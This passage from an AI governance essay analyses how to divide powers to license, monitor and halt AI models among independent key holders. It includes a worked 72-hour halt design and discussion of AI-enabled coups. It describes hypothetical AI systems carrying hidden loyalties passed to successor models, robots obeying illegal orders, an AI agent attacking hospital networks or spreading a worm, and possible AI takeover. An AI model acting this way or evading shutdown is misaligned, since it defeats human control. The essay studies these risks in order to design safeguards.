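A developer might also avoid them by training in a secret data centre. According to Baker, the strongest systems for checking compliance with nuclear treaties have had no known major failures. But an earlier system, which concentrated on sites that states had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones.

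The power to renew chip licences is riskier to divide because the chips stop working if the holders fail to agree. Failing to agree on a change to chip rules is usually safer, but few holders can tell what a software update will do.

Monitoring data is technically easy to put under joint control. Chips could encrypt records of their work so that at least three of five holders would have to cooperate to read them. However, a trade secret can't be taken back once someone has read it, so it is better to collect fewer secrets. For example, Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

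*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) suggests building a data centre that rival states have all verified, where they could run checks on private data without revealing it. Key holders might then need to unseal records only if a check finds something suspicious.

### Why permission is easier to divide than shutdown

Running a large AI model takes chips, electricity, a copy of the model and people to operate it. Anyone who can withhold one of these can stop the model. A licensing scheme adds one more requirement, a signature that several parties must supply jointly. But requiring several parties to approve a shutdown does not remove anyone's existing ability to cause one.

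Suppose the United States, China and France agree that nobody may stop a large data centre without the consent of two of them. France can still cut the electricity to a data centre near Paris, and the company that runs a model there can still switch the model off. The agreement could make both acts unlawful. If the chips obeyed only stop orders signed by two of the states, the agreement could also prevent France from remotely stopping chips in Texas on its own. But it would not give the other two states any means of keeping the French data centre running.

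Letting several people each stop a dangerous system without asking the others is often useful. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, explains in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. This becomes much harder if AI has spread a computer worm, because somebody would have to stop every copy on every device at the same time.

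Halting all large-scale computing has the opposite problem, since it needs many parties to act. If four states host 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the world's AI computing power, cutting the total by 90% requires the three largest to switch off their data centres, so each of those three has a veto whatever voting rule a treaty sets. Chips that stopped working unless their licence was renewed would remove those vetoes, but they would also let the key holders stop computing in every country.

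States would also find it harder to verify a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies than rules for data centre computing. Harack and colleagues judge that neither could be verified today. They expect that five years of serious effort would change the answer to "yes" for the rules but only to "maybe" for the emergency system.

### An illustrative 72-hour halt

A government could let one official act quickly without letting that official keep a model off for long. The following design is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it:

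- One official may order a company to halt a model for up to 72 hours.
- The halt then lapses unless at least three of five independent key holders have confirmed it. A confirmation lasts 30 days, and three holders can renew it.
- After a halt lapses, the official may not halt the same model again for 30 days unless three holders approve in advance.

The order of events resembles that of a British urgent warrant. If a halt lapsed, the company could restart the model without anyone's permission.

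Suppose an AI agent starts attacking hospital networks on a Friday evening. The official orders a halt at six, and the company switches the model off that night. The holders have until six on Monday to examine the evidence. If each has a 95% chance of being available and, when available, a 90% chance of recognizing the emergency, at least three will confirm the halt about 97.6% of the time. In the other 2.4% of cases, the company could lawfully restart a dangerous model. But if the holders had to approve the halt before it took effect, the attack would continue while they read the evidence.

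Suppose the official has blamed the wrong model. If the holders refuse to confirm the halt, customers lose the service for three days at most. If each holder has a 20% chance of being fooled, the chance that at least three are fooled is about 5.8%. That figure assumes they judge independently, so they should see the original records and hear from the company instead of relying on the official's summary. The design could also let three holders end a halt early. Under the three-day limit, Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would have lapsed on Monday 15 June unless three holders had supported it. It remained in force until 30 June.

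A captured official could do real damage in three days, for example by switching off a network's AI defense system just before an attack. The official could also halt every large model at once, because the 30-day ban applies to each model separately. A monthly limit on halts would prevent this, but it might also block necessary halts in an emergency involving several models.

The captured official might instead do nothing when a model is dangerous. Using the opening section's invented figures, giving the same power to a second official in another agency would reduce from 10% to 1% the chance that an attacker controls everyone who can order a halt. But it would raise from 10% to 19% the chance that an attacker controls at least one official and can order a malicious halt.

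Three captured holders could not start a halt themselves. They could extend one indefinitely with the help of a captured official, but an attacker has only about a 0.09% chance of capturing both the official and three holders. A likelier danger is that captured holders would refuse to confirm a justified halt. An attacker who wanted to keep a dangerous model running would have a 0.86% chance of capturing three holders, and would then only have to wait 72 hours for the halt to expire.

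### Keeping the holders independent

These risks are low only if an attacker has to capture the holders separately. Suppose a president appoints two of the five and those two always obey. An attacker who captures the president then needs only one more holder, so the risk that an attacker controls a majority rises from 0.86% to about 2.8%. If the president controls three holders, the risk is 10%, the same as with a single official. It would be safer for five bodies to appoint one holder each, for example the highest court, the governing party in the legislature, the main opposition party, the national science academy and an association of hospitals.

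Fixed terms would stop a president from dismissing holders who refused. If the five served staggered ten-year terms, a seat would open every two years, and a president who filled every vacancy would not gain a majority until the fifth or sixth year in office. Longer terms would delay this further, but the holders' technical knowledge might go out of date.

A government could also weaken the panel by lawful means. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) warns that democratic erosion often happens through formally lawful steps, and that later politicians can study stable procedures from inside the state to find their limits. For example, a government might appoint four holders in addition to the original five and leave the threshold at three, so that its own appointees could confirm any halt. Changes to the panel's size, threshold or appointment rules should therefore need wider agreement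 than a halt does.

Where the holders live also affects who can pressure them. If three live in one country, its government might be able to coerce enough of them to confirm a halt. If only two live there, most of the holders are foreign, and few governments would accept a foreign majority controlling a power over their own companies. A national scheme would therefore probably need holders from separate institutions, while an international one could choose them from different countries.

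Succession rules need to cover vacancies as well as coups. If two of the five seats are empty, all three remaining holders must agree to confirm a halt, so each has a veto. If three are empty, the remaining two cannot confirm one. The body that appoints each holder should name a deputy in advance, so that a government cannot disable the panel by delaying appointments.

Threats to key holders are harder to guard against. A joint signature can hide which three holders signed, so a blackmailer could not easily check whether a holder had obeyed, although whoever coordinated the signing would know who signed. This secrecy also makes it harder for courts and voters to hold the signers responsible. Publishing the names after a year would be a reasonable compromise.

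Key holders can lose their independence without being threatened if they rely on the same adviser. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares officials who approve AI-written drafts with China's Ming emperors, who kept the power to approve decisions while others drafted them. An official who wrongly overrides an AI system takes all the blame, but one who follows its advice can often blame the system. If all five holders used the same AI system to assess evidence, anyone who controlled it could influence all five decisions.

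### When machines replace people who might refuse

Besides formal approvals, leaders have always been restrained by their need for other people to carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this second restraint by replacing soldiers, officials and workers with systems loyal to one person.

One cited example of human refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Richard Nixon. His deputy also refused, but a third official carried out the order. Refusal does not always stop a determined leader, but it can expose the abuse and damage the leader.

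Davidson and colleagues imagine a military hurriedly buying robots during an international crisis. The manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but does not specify which takes priority. The robots might then follow illegal orders that human soldiers would have refused. In another scenario, the head of an AI company has its AI workforce build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models pass it on to their successors, which eventually include military systems.

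*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the related argument that a government cannot antagonize its police and soldiers too much, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would weaken that check and could make protests easier to suppress. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how an executive and a few trusted researchers could misuse privileged access to a company's newest model.

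These scenarios are hypothetical, and Davidson and colleagues assume AI far more capable than anything available when they wrote. But if they are right, rules that depend on human obedience will weaken. The dual key in Bosnia worked because pilots would not bomb without both approvals. Robot pilots loyal to one commander might bomb without the second approval, whereas a chip that checked signatures would still reject an invalid order. A leader with enough loyal robots could still seize the key holders or the data centres.

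A shutdown power could help someone stage such a coup. Davidson and colleagues identify exclusive access to powerful AI as one of the main risks, and a leader could gain it by halting every rival's model. This is a strong reason to divide any power that can stop some models while leaving others running.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI companies require several people's permission to use models without guardrails, and have several people review code. They admit that two people might conspire to approve malicious code, and they want security measures that also restrain senior executives. Governments and companies could also sign contracts that let either side veto especially dangerous projects. Davidson and colleagues think such contracts are particularly promising because they would be relatively easy to arrange.

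A powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards before attempting a coup. Davidson and colleagues accept this but reply that removing some of them would take more than one person, and that safeguards might stop a leader from ever seeing an opportunity.

Readers raised other objections in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post presenting the report. One suggested that leaders who feared a coup might appoint their own allies to supervise AI laboratories. Another replied that any individual or small group trying to gain control this way would probably fail, and so would do better to cooperate with others to prevent a coup by anyone. This advice makes sense for someone with little power but is less persuasive to a president who already controls appointments.

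Readers also debated whether preventing a human coup could make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves. If an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as a human coup, a safeguard that made it even slightly more likely could do more harm than good. One reply was that a human coup would itself give disloyal AI an opening, because most humans would oppose the plotters, who would then have to trust their AI systems. Independent audits for hidden loyalties could reduce both dangers. Requiring several approvals for every shutdown is less clearly beneficial, because it protects against a corrupt official but slows the response to a dangerous AI system.

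*The coup that arrived early* argues that exclusive access to superhuman hacking ability arrived with Anthropic's Mythos. But Anthropic shared the model with outside organizations, and the government could force Anthropic to withdraw it. The episode shows how few people can control a powerful model, but not that any of them was close to being able to stage a coup.

### Divide the power, trust one official, or do not create it

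The main reason to divide a power is that no appointment process can guarantee an honest official. This argument is strongest for licensing training runs and changing chip rules, where there is usually time to obtain several approvals. A state that joins an international scheme may also insist on a veto, as the approvers in flexHEG would. However, requiring several approvals to start an emergency halt could let the harm continue.

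Supporters of a single official can point to speed and clear responsibility. If a mistaken shutdown closes hospitals, Congress knows whom to question and a court knows whose reasons to examine, whereas five key holders could blame one another. One official can also give hospitals time to switch to backup systems without first negotiating with a panel. But accountability after the event works only if the official must publish reasons and someone else can overturn the decision. In Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of Rozenshtein's article, the main complaint about the Anthropic shutdown is that the government had great power but no coherent legal framework for using it.

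Others would prefer that governments not create these powers at all. A Reason article blames the weakness of America's commercial drone industry partly on years of approvals and paperwork, and warns that a mandatory kill switch could hold back AI too. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that a mandatory switch would itself cause disaster. A hacker who gained control of it might be able to turn off the AI systems defending a power grid. Papernot told AFP, in a report republished by NDTV, that as institutions come to depend on AI, cutting off its computing power will also stop legitimate services, at "enormous" cost.

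This position is most convincing for a remote switch that could stop chips worldwide. No such switch exists, so nobody can capture it. If one were built, dividing control would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it. The argument is weaker for halting a single model, because governments can already cut a data centre's electricity or, like Lutnick, stretch an existing law. Public fear also makes them likely to act in a crisis. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development. If legislators refuse to write rules for halting a model, an official may have to invent them during an emergency.
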